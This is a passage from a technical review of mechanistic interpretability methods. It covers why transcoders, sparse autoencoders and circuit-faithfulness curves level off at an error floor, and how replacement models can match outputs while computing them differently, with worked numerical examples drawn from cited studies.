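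The linear model of x₁x₂ discussed earlier also had an error floor, but it received both inputs and needed a different form. Here the linear form is exactly right, and the model needs more input. A direct test is to add the missing position and refit the model. If this lowers the error, and adding a position from an unrelated text doesn't, some input was missing. An unchanged error doesn't rule out missing input, because the component might compute something like x_t x_{t−1}, which a linear model can't predict even from both positions. The test is therefore safer with a flexible model, such as a wide dense MLP.

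### Attention outputs and multi-token transcoders

In a transformer's first layer, the residual stream at "she" depends only on that token and perhaps its position in the text. A model that reads only this position must predict the same attention output whether the sentence began with "Ana" or "Maria". In later layers, earlier attention has copied some context into the stream, so the error may level off at a lower value. But Jermyn and colleagues note that the stream at one position doesn't fully determine the attention output.

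An SAE trained on attention outputs avoids this problem because it receives the vector it has to rebuild. However, it doesn't show which positions the information came from. Jermyn and colleagues therefore developed multi-token transcoders, which read the residual stream at every position and work in three steps:

1. An encoder computes latents z_f at each source position j, as in an SAE.
2. Each latent's activation moves to later positions through its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns.
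3. At the destination i, each latent scales one decoder direction and adds it to the prediction.

Together these steps give

ŷ_i = Σ_f d_f Σ_{j ≤ i} (Σ_h c_fh a^h_ij) z_f(j)

Here a^h_ij is the weight that head h of the original network gives to position j, and the transcoder learns the mixing weights c_fh. Suppose two heads give "Ana" weights of 0.8 and 0.4 when the network processes "she". A latent with a mixing weight of 0.5 for each head carries 0.6 of its activation from "Ana" to "she". An extra pattern, in which every position attends only to itself, lets a latent behave like one in an ordinary transcoder.

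The team trained these transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model. Many latents used only their own position when the target was the whole residual stream after the layer. Far fewer did when the target was only the attention output, but there were still some, so attention heads apparently do some purely local computation.

### One head for each latent

The mixing of patterns follows a toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where a network learned to fit five attention behaviours into two heads. If real networks do this too, each behaviour may be spread over several heads, and each head may take part in several behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition.

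Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders whose latents could each use only one head's pattern. At equal error, these usually needed an L0 two to four times as high as unrestricted transcoders did, and their latents linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. Both versions read every position, so missing input can't explain the difference. The extra L0 is about what we would expect if behaviours were typically spread over two to four heads, because a behaviour that used three heads with different patterns would need three latents in the restricted transcoder.

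This is good evidence for spreading but weaker evidence for superposition. Two induction heads with slightly different patterns would also make the restricted version perform worse, even if neither head did anything else. Mixing heads freely also creates patterns that no single head has. For example, many latents attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The restricted version may also be harder to train, because a latent that settles on the wrong head early may get no signal to switch.

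In another test, the team took the latents from an SAE and trained only the part that moves them, again with one head per latent. Except at very low L0, this did no better than a single-head transcoder trained as a whole, and sometimes did much worse. They concluded that what a head moves is probably linked to where it moves it. But even without such a link, an encoder trained to reconstruct its input would often be a poor choice for predicting attention outputs.

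### Two layers at once

A behaviour could also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with SAEs on value vectors, which hold the information that heads would move from a position if another position attended to it. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on the joined vectors of both layers. The joint SAE had about half the combined L0 of the two separate SAEs at equal normalised error, or a normalised error about 0.3 lower at equal L0.

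The second figure may be too large because the team combined the two separate errors by adding them and dividing by √2. If both SAEs have an error of 0.30, this gives 0.42, but the normalised error for the joined vectors would be 0.30. The rule could explain the whole gap of 0.3 only if the separate errors were about 0.72, so some advantage probably remains.

A more serious problem is that both layers compute their value vectors from the same residual stream. A feature that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets of vectors, and a joint SAE needs only one latent for it. This would halve L0 even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated things. Sharing latents across layers also helps outside attention. Shi and colleagues report that a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents, reached a lower loss on an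 18-layer model than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. The value-vector result therefore shows that layers share information, but not that they share an attention behaviour.

### How many directions a behaviour writes

Each latent in a multi-token transcoder writes in only one direction, so a behaviour that moves many kinds of information, such as induction, should appear as a cluster of latents with similar mixtures of heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, and a two-layer value SAE gave a similar result. They had expected many small clusters for simple associations between words and a few large ones for copying, but now think the output ranks of attention behaviours form a continuum.

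Cluster size is an indirect measure of rank, though. A cluster of fifty latents may write in only five independent directions, and a dictionary may contain more latents for common behaviours than for rare ones. Word frequencies follow a power law, so cluster sizes could partly reflect how often each behaviour occurs. Measuring the rank of the decoder directions within each cluster would be a better test.

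### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is the replacement layer that He and colleagues used in the rank comparison described earlier. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, it learns its own attention patterns. Each unit reads one direction and writes one, so its output-value matrix has rank 1, but its query-key circuit keeps the full dimension of the original heads. A layer has about 6,000 units in Pythia-160M, with 64 active per token, and about 32,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, with 128 active per token.

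The table compares three ways of setting the query-key weights.

| Query-key weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and kept fixed | 12.4% |

In the last version, each unit has to use one original head's pattern, much like a latent in a single-head transcoder. This raises error by only about one percentage point, from 11.2% to 12.4%, but that may be compatible with the factor of 2 to 4 in L0. If error fell as L0^(−0.2), for example, getting back to 11.2% would take about 1.7 times as many active units.

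He et al. also estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each Lorsa unit. One head accounted for at least 90% of the contribution in about half of the units. About a quarter needed two heads to reach that share, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The average is therefore at least 1.9 heads, near the low end of what Anthropic's result suggests.

Lorsa receives the same input as the layer it replaces, so the remaining 11% can't come from missing input. SAEs on the same outputs had lower error, as expected, since they receive the outputs they are trained to reconstruct. The Lorsa and SAE errors rose and fell together across layers and tokens, and their directions were also correlated. He et al. suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or nonlinear or dense parts of the activations.

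Poor training could also contribute, given the many inactive units mentioned earlier. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing Lorsa units inside the subspaces that the original heads use. If attention outputs fill only a small part of the residual stream, units initialized in random directions may rarely be useful and so may never become active.

### SAEs that use context

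An ordinary SAE also receives the whole activation it has to reconstruct, but information from earlier positions could still reduce the number of active latents it needs. In a long passage about cosmology, an SAE may need an active latent for the topic at every token. A model that carried the topic forward from earlier tokens could use that latent for something else.

A model restricted to one position can't use the considerable information that earlier positions carry about the current activation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that combinations of the previous 500 activations could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This overstates how predictable an activation is, because they fitted the combination to the current activation itself. In a 2,000-dimensional space, even 500 random vectors would capture a quarter of the variance. An attention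 module trained to build the activation from earlier positions explained only 29% to 40% of the variance.

Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, adds a sparse code for what this module leaves unexplained. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 73% to 79% of the variance, depending on the kind of text, compared with 72% to 79% for the best ordinary SAE. Using the context brought almost no gain, even though the predicted part of the code is dense and so doesn't count towards the sparsity limit.

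Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of past positions more directly. They let each latent's activation at an earlier token add to a trained SAE's current reconstruction, with one learned weight per latent. The previous token's latents removed 0.4% to 0.9% of the error, while latents from unrelated text removed none. The gain is small, but it might be larger if past latents could also contribute in new directions.

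They then trained a persistent SAE, in which each latent j keeps a running state

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The new activations a_j are sparse, and the learned λ_j sets how slowly each state fades. They compared this design with four others, giving all five the same width (16,384), limit of about 20 new active latents per token, and 500 million training tokens. BatchTopK is an ordinary SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. The design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reads one position at a time, but its training rewards some latents for staying similar on neighbouring tokens.

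| Design | Reads earlier positions | Nonzero entries in the decoder's input (Pythia, Gemma) | Unexplained, Pythia-160M | Unexplained, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | No | 19, 20 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| Matryoshka | No | 19, 20 | 0.090 | 0.293 |
| Temporal SAE | No | 19, 20 | 0.076 | 0.298 |
| Persistent SAE | Yes | 476, 560 | 0.067 | 0.275 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Yes | 2,661, 3,678 | 0.087 | 0.377 |

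The persistent SAE did about as well as BatchTopK. When Luo and colleagues limited both decoders to the 20 largest entries, the persistent SAE did slightly worse, at 0.079 against 0.071 on Pythia and 0.311 against 0.283 on Gemma. Temporal Feature Analysis did worse here than in the tests by Lubana and colleagues. Undertraining may be part of the reason, since its attention module has about a billion parameters and it trained on half as many tokens as in those tests.

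These comparisons suggest that reading only one position is not a major cause of SAE error. But they all use one width, so they don't show whether adding context would change the error floor.

Using context can still change what an SAE's latents represent. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. About 35% of the latents in one such SAE tracked a high-level concept, compared with 17% in a token-level SAE with the same width, sparsity limit and training data.

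Another SAE from Wang and colleagues reads one passage and predicts the average activation of its neighbour, so by design it lacks some of the information it needs. They therefore divide the variance it explains by the variance a dense network explains from the same input. If the SAE explained 27% and the dense network 30%, for example, the score would be 90%, and most of the unexplained 73% would probably come from missing input rather than the sparse form. The dense network is also a fitted model, with 1,024 hidden units, so the passage might contain more information about its neighbour than this network uses.

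## Circuits that stop improving as parts are added

A transcoder imitates one layer, whereas a circuit is meant to account for a whole behaviour. It keeps some of the network's parts and disables the rest, so researchers enlarge it by keeping more nodes or edges. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure how much of the behaviour survives, which they call faithfulness, as

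faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the network's average score on a task, such as how much more likely it makes "are" than "is" after "The teachers". M is the intact network, C is the network with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the network with every part disabled. Disabling, or ablating, a part means replacing its output with its average over the task's examples. If M scores 5, C scores 4 and ∅ scores 1, the faithfulness is 3/4.

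A faithfulness curve plots a circuit's faithfulness against its size. Unlike an SAE's error curve, it has a fixed end point, because a circuit that keeps every part is the network itself and has a faithfulness of 1. A curve that flattens at 0.7 must therefore rise again as the remaining parts are added. The exception is a circuit made of SAE latents, whose faithfulness need not reach 1 if it leaves out the SAEs' errors. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit omits parts that work against the right answer. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the area between the curve and 1 as well as the area under the curve. It samples ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

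A circuit may improve slowly as parts are added because they are the wrong kind of part. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues reproduced most of the behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes, mainly SAE latents, but needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. The advantage of latents is disputed. *MIB* found them no better than neurons for locating the variables a network uses, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits of neurons can be small too.

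### Parts that matter only together

Many search methods score each part separately and keep the parts with the highest scores. This can create a plateau when parts interact. Suppose a network's score on a task is

m = 6ab + 2c + d + e

where each letter is 1 if that part works normally and 0 if it is ablated. The intact network scores 10. Starting from the fully ablated network, restoring c adds 2, and restoring d or e adds 1. Restoring a or b alone adds nothing. A circuit built in this order has a faithfulness of 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.4. It stays at 0.4 when we add a, and jumps to 1 when we add b. In a network with thousands of parts that each help slightly, a and b would come near the end, and the curve would look flat almost throughout. Yet a circuit of only a and b has a faithfulness of 0.6.

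We would have found both by removing parts from the intact network, because the network loses 6 points when either one is removed. But this fails when one part can substitute for another. If we replace 6ab with 6(a + b − ab), the network gets the 6 points as long as a or b works. Removing either one then changes nothing, although restoring either one to the ablated network adds 6.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these two cases AND gates and OR gates. They show that removal finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoration does the reverse. A search that removes parts one at a time will usually keep one member of an OR gate, because b becomes essential once a is gone. The resulting circuit can have perfect faithfulness and still lack half of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches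 and classify edges found only by removal as AND, edges found only by restoration as OR, and edges found by both as additive. If the two searches use mismatched cut-offs, some additive edges are misclassified. They found that in language models, OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions.

Faster methods have another weakness. Edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates the effect of an edge by multiplying the change in its signal by the gradient of the score. In the OR example, the gradient for a is 6(1 − b), which is zero when b works, and the gradient for b is likewise zero when a works, so the method misses both parts. It also fails for every edge if the score is the KL divergence from the intact network. That divergence is at its minimum when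 nothing has been ablated, so all its gradients are zero.

Testing parts in pairs would reveal these interactions, but 1,000 parts form about 500,000 pairs, and some mechanisms may need three or more parts at once.

### Separating token positions

Automatic searches often add up an edge's scores over all token positions. If an edge scores +5 at the subject of a sentence and −5 at the verb, its total is zero and the search drops it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions also outranks one that scores 8 at a single position.

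Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of sentences changed. Ranking edges by their strongest position instead of their total changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a change of sample.

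The method scores each edge separately at every position and includes the attention edges that run between positions. To combine sentences of different lengths, it divides each one into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could define these spans about as usefully as people did when it was told which tokens most affected the network's prediction.

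They also tested the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that distinguish positions reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position must keep an edge at every position, even if it needs the edge at only one. Still, if the curve rises much earlier once positions are separate, merging them was at least part of the reason for the plateau. This check works only for prompts with a common structure, since the spans must appear in the same order in every example.

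### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A further problem with circuits made of transcoder latents is that transcoders don't reproduce the network exactly. For the prompt they are studying, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The result matches the network's output on that prompt exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence of a good explanation.

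The result is drawn as an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The added corrections appear as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher who traces a computation back to an error node can't trace it any further. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

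Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the contributions, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that runs entirely through latents. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

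Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one latent and 30% from an error node. The latent gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The completeness score is the average of 0.7 and 0.8 with weights of 1 and 0.7, which is 0.74.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt, using dictionaries with 10 million latents on their 18-layer model.

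| Replacement | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because path lengths differ. If each step retains a share q of the influence, a path of L steps retains about q^L. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. These lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual scores. The cross-layer transcoder therefore seems to do better mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because its errors at each step are smaller.

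On average over many prompts, larger dictionaries brought "large but diminishing returns" on these scores. As with an error curve, diminishing returns don't establish a ceiling. The larger dictionaries also trained for longer, so the trend combines the effects of dictionary size and training time.

Pruning produces another flattening curve. When researchers delete the less influential nodes to make a graph readable, they count the deleted nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236. Error nodes limit the completeness of even the unpruned graph, and keeping more nodes can never raise completeness above that graph's score.

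Completeness and replacement scores are hard to compare between studies. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although its transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. One suggested reason is that longer conversations spread the computation over more latents.

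A graph can also score well while missing an interaction. In the earlier induction example, where a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Haiku's answer connects the first "Sally" directly to the output. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" because the method takes attention patterns as given. Error nodes don't show this omission, or whether the latents work the way the network does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that some latents for the Greater-Than task behaved differently from the neurons that earlier research had identified.

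### What happens when the errors are removed

Marks and colleagues also treat SAE errors as nodes, so they can test how much a circuit depends on those errors. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing all the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance and lowered the highest performance that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of scoring nodes.

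Residual-stream errors do more damage than attention or MLP errors, but this doesn't show that they contain more task-specific information that the latents lack. *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls the result unsurprising, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests a simpler reason for it. All communication between earlier and later layers passes through the residual stream, while each attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. If an MLP output is a tenth as long as the stream it joins, an error of 20% of the output's squared length is only 0.2% of the stream's squared length.

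Removing the errors may also hurt because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. In GPT-2 small, as described earlier, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as random changes with realistic statistics. Inserting errors from a different prompt would be a useful control. These errors would have a realistic size and direction but the wrong content, so if performance recovered, the original content probably didn't matter. Restoring only the linearly predictable part of each error would help show whether ordinary missing features are responsible.

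In the opposite experiment, Marks and colleagues left every error in place and ablated only a few latents. The network could no longer do the task, so the errors were not enough on their own. Like a and b in the earlier example, the latents and the errors seem to be needed together. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of the behaviour belongs to each.

Error nodes also complicate the comparison with neurons. An error node is a whole vector and can contain far more information than one neuron, so counting nodes makes circuits that include errors look smaller than they are. Small circuits can also leave much of a behaviour unexplained. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

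### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

All these curves depend on ablation, which can disturb the parts that a circuit keeps. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They ran four search methods, including edge attribution patching, on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in small networks with known mechanisms. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same task.

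For each pair of circuits, they judged one better if it gave the intact network's answer more often on new prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. They also scored both circuits by KL divergence, a common measure of faithfulness, using three kinds of ablation. The table shows the share of pairs in which the worse circuit got the better score.

| Replacement for the signals outside the circuit | Pretrained language models | Networks with known mechanisms |
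|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average signals | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, or slightly fewer because of ties, so faithfulness with zeros was little better than chance in the pretrained models. With signals from another prompt, two measures other than KL divergence also misranked pairs in these models. The error rate was 16.4% for the difference in score between right and wrong answers and 17.6% for the difference in probability.

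Many of the mistakes were small. With signals from another prompt, the wrongly preferred circuits in the pretrained models were worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also expected, because KL divergence covers every possible answer, while the comparison standard uses only the chosen answer. That standard also comes from running the circuits with signals from another prompt, which probably favours the first row of the table and means that the "better" circuit is better only under one kind of ablation.

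Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Suppose a part outside the circuit outputs only 0 or 4, equally often. Average ablation replaces its output with 2, a value the circuit's parts may never have received, so they may respond in a way they never would in the intact network. One circuit can then score higher than another because it tolerates such inputs better.

To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact network's signals around both circuits. In 96 of them, some set of restored signals gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so some rankings might have flipped by luck. It would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available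 groups of connections was enough to correct the ranking, so rankings can depend on a few incoming signals.

These results weaken any conclusion drawn from the shape of a faithfulness curve. Each point is the score of one chosen circuit under one kind of ablation. If the search picks a circuit that is merely robust to the ablation, the curve can level off even though a better circuit of the same size exists. The score may also miss a real improvement. A larger circuit leaves fewer signals to replace, so the distortion changes along the curve, and part of a late rise could come from less disruption rather than from the added parts. Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size, so they did not measure how much this changes whole curves. Repeating a curve with several kinds of ablation would be a sensible minimum, though agreement between them would not rule out a shared bias.

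### Statistical tests of a circuit

A curve also lacks a standard for deciding whether a given level of faithfulness is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose tests that supply one. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the network to outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is disabled, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the network's.
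- Minimality requires every edge to matter more than edges on randomly added paths usually do.

The tests covered two circuits built into networks by hand and four found in trained networks. The six included the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, and the docstring circuit, which completes descriptions of computer code.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
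| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that scores 0.001 lower than the network on every prompt would fail. But a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no significant departure from the ideal, so a circuit passes more easily when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

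Minimality is the most useful of the three tests for interpreting a plateau. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and a fifth of those in the circuit for indirect objects, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. If these edges were added late, the curve would be flat there because they do almost nothing. Failing the independence test suggests that relevant parts remain outside the circuit, such as the backup paths in an OR gate.

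Looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for Greater-Than and indirect objects were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. This is easier to achieve than it seems, because a random circuit of that size will often lack something important. If it keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, its chance of containing all of 100 particular edges is only about 3 in 100,000.

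The other test is whether disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling random edges. Oddly, for the same two tasks, disabling the entire network did less damage than disabling the circuit alone when Shi and colleagues replaced signals with those from a slightly altered prompt. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, so the result came from the choice of ablation. Statistical tests can show whether a score is unusual, but they do not remove distortions caused by the ablation that produced it.

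## Low error from the wrong mechanism

An error floor counts against a form once researchers have ruled out other causes, such as missing input and poor training. But zero error doesn't confirm a form, because it shows only that some model of that form gives the right outputs on the inputs tested, and very different computations can do that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about replacement models, arguing that matching outputs tests behaviour and so can't distinguish two models that behave alike.

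Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. We could invent a separate set of weights for each text in a training set, which gives the network's output on that text, and switch it on only when that text occurs. Together, these weights would have zero error on the training set, but we could build them without looking inside the network.

Trained models can also have low error when their parts are wrong. For example, the SAE in *Sparse Transformer* had a low normalised error of 0.038, but its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true ones.

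Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its output the same way as the part of the model it replaces. It is a stricter standard than a circuit's faithfulness score, which measures only how closely the outputs match.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes a case simple enough to show exactly where a transcoder goes wrong. The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each input, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

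y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs finds almost exactly this solution.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra latent, which adds

ReLU(s p · x − b) p

to the output, where s and b are numbers set by training. With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p and zero for most other inputs. The latent recognises p and writes the correct answer for it. The original layer has no such unit and handles p by taking three separate absolute values.

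The sparsity penalty rewards this memorisation. The exact solution needs three active latents at p, while memorising p needs only one, which avoids the penalty on the other two each time p occurs. But the ordinary latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ now have to stay off at p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's transcoder they had rotated to do so. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) is zero at p and still correct when x₁ is positive and the other two are zero, but at (0.8, 0.8, 0, ...) it gives 0.4 instead of 0.8.

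Memorising therefore lowers the average loss only if the reduction in the penalty at p outweighs the extra error elsewhere. On average, that reduction is proportional to the frequency of p multiplied by the weight of the penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether memorising latents form.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary. Language models probably do memorise some repeated texts, and a latent that memorises those texts would be correct. We can call the memorising latent here a mistake only because we know how the original layer works.

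### Matching the Jacobian

The memorising latent gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.99, only y₁ changes in the original layer. In the transcoder with s = 1, all three outputs fall by 0.01. For these three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at p are

original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing whole Jacobians during training would be extremely expensive, but there is a shortcut. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, then

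E‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Training only has to compare how the two layers respond to a random direction, which is cheap.

This works against memorisation because a single latent has a Jacobian of rank 1, while the original layer's Jacobian at p has rank 3. However it is scaled, one latent leaves at least two-thirds of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian unmatched. Repeating p more often now increases the penalty for memorising it as well as the benefit. In Olah's experiment, the memorising latent disappeared, although the ordinary latents stayed slightly rotated.

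A transcoder could also correct its Jacobian using latents that add almost nothing to a sparsity penalty based on activation size. For example, suppose a latent contributes 0.01 × ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) to y₁. At x₁ = 1, its activation is 0.01 and it adds only 0.0001 to the output, but the slope of its contribution is 1. A penalty that comes closer to counting active latents reduces the advantage of using such latents. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

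Even a genuine match to the Jacobian may be undesirable if it is perfect. Suppose the network spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help represent other features. Olah expects that when the feature is active, the Jacobian will have one strong direction for it and nine weak ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce interference as if it were part of the computation. The low Jacobian scores of real transcoders may therefore overstate how much of the computation they miss.

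Jacobian matching also can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same function, because functions that agree throughout a region have the same Jacobian there. Olah argues that in a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian across many inputs nearly determines the weights. Over several layers, however, different sequences of steps can compute the same function.

### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an example with two layers. Its network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the true steps. The first layer has four neurons:

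e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are zero. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents, and none of its second-layer latents ever activated. Four of the eight corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected equal pairs and cancelled the outputs that should be zero. The transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer, which cannot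 write to later layers, found the second step.

The network and the transcoder respond differently to an intervention. When a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, the neurons e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 between the layers, the network's answer changes to 0, but the transcoder's answer stays at 1 because it comes directly from the inputs.

The study attributes this to the sparsity penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on an active latent depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder directions. If each direction has length 1, sixteen of them form a vector of length √16 = 4, whereas sixteen separate latents would have a total length of 16. The penalty also levels off as its input grows, so extra decoder directions add even less to it. In transcoders that keep only the k largest latents, extra directions add no penalty at all.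 A latent already active in an early layer can therefore take over the work of later layers with little or no added penalty.

This probably does not fully explain the toy result. A faithful copy would need one latent per neuron. Each neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs, so on average only 1.25 latents would be active (assuming the reconstruction can include a constant offset), but the trained transcoder used about two. Training evidently converged on the shortcut even though a sparser, faithful solution existed.

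### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same study looked for signs of shortcuts in language models. It trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer in each. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. Shortcuts would produce this difference, but so would the intended use of a cross-layer transcoder, which is to represent a feature once even if it persists through many layers. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts and intended use can look identical.

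On Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction with the cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily with depth.

The two tools led to different explanations of why the model continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT software licence, with "sell". The per-layer graph included latents for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

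The steering result shows that these directions can affect the output, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The researchers concede that Gemma may have memorised the passage, in which case the per-layer transcoders added a step that the model doesn't perform.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

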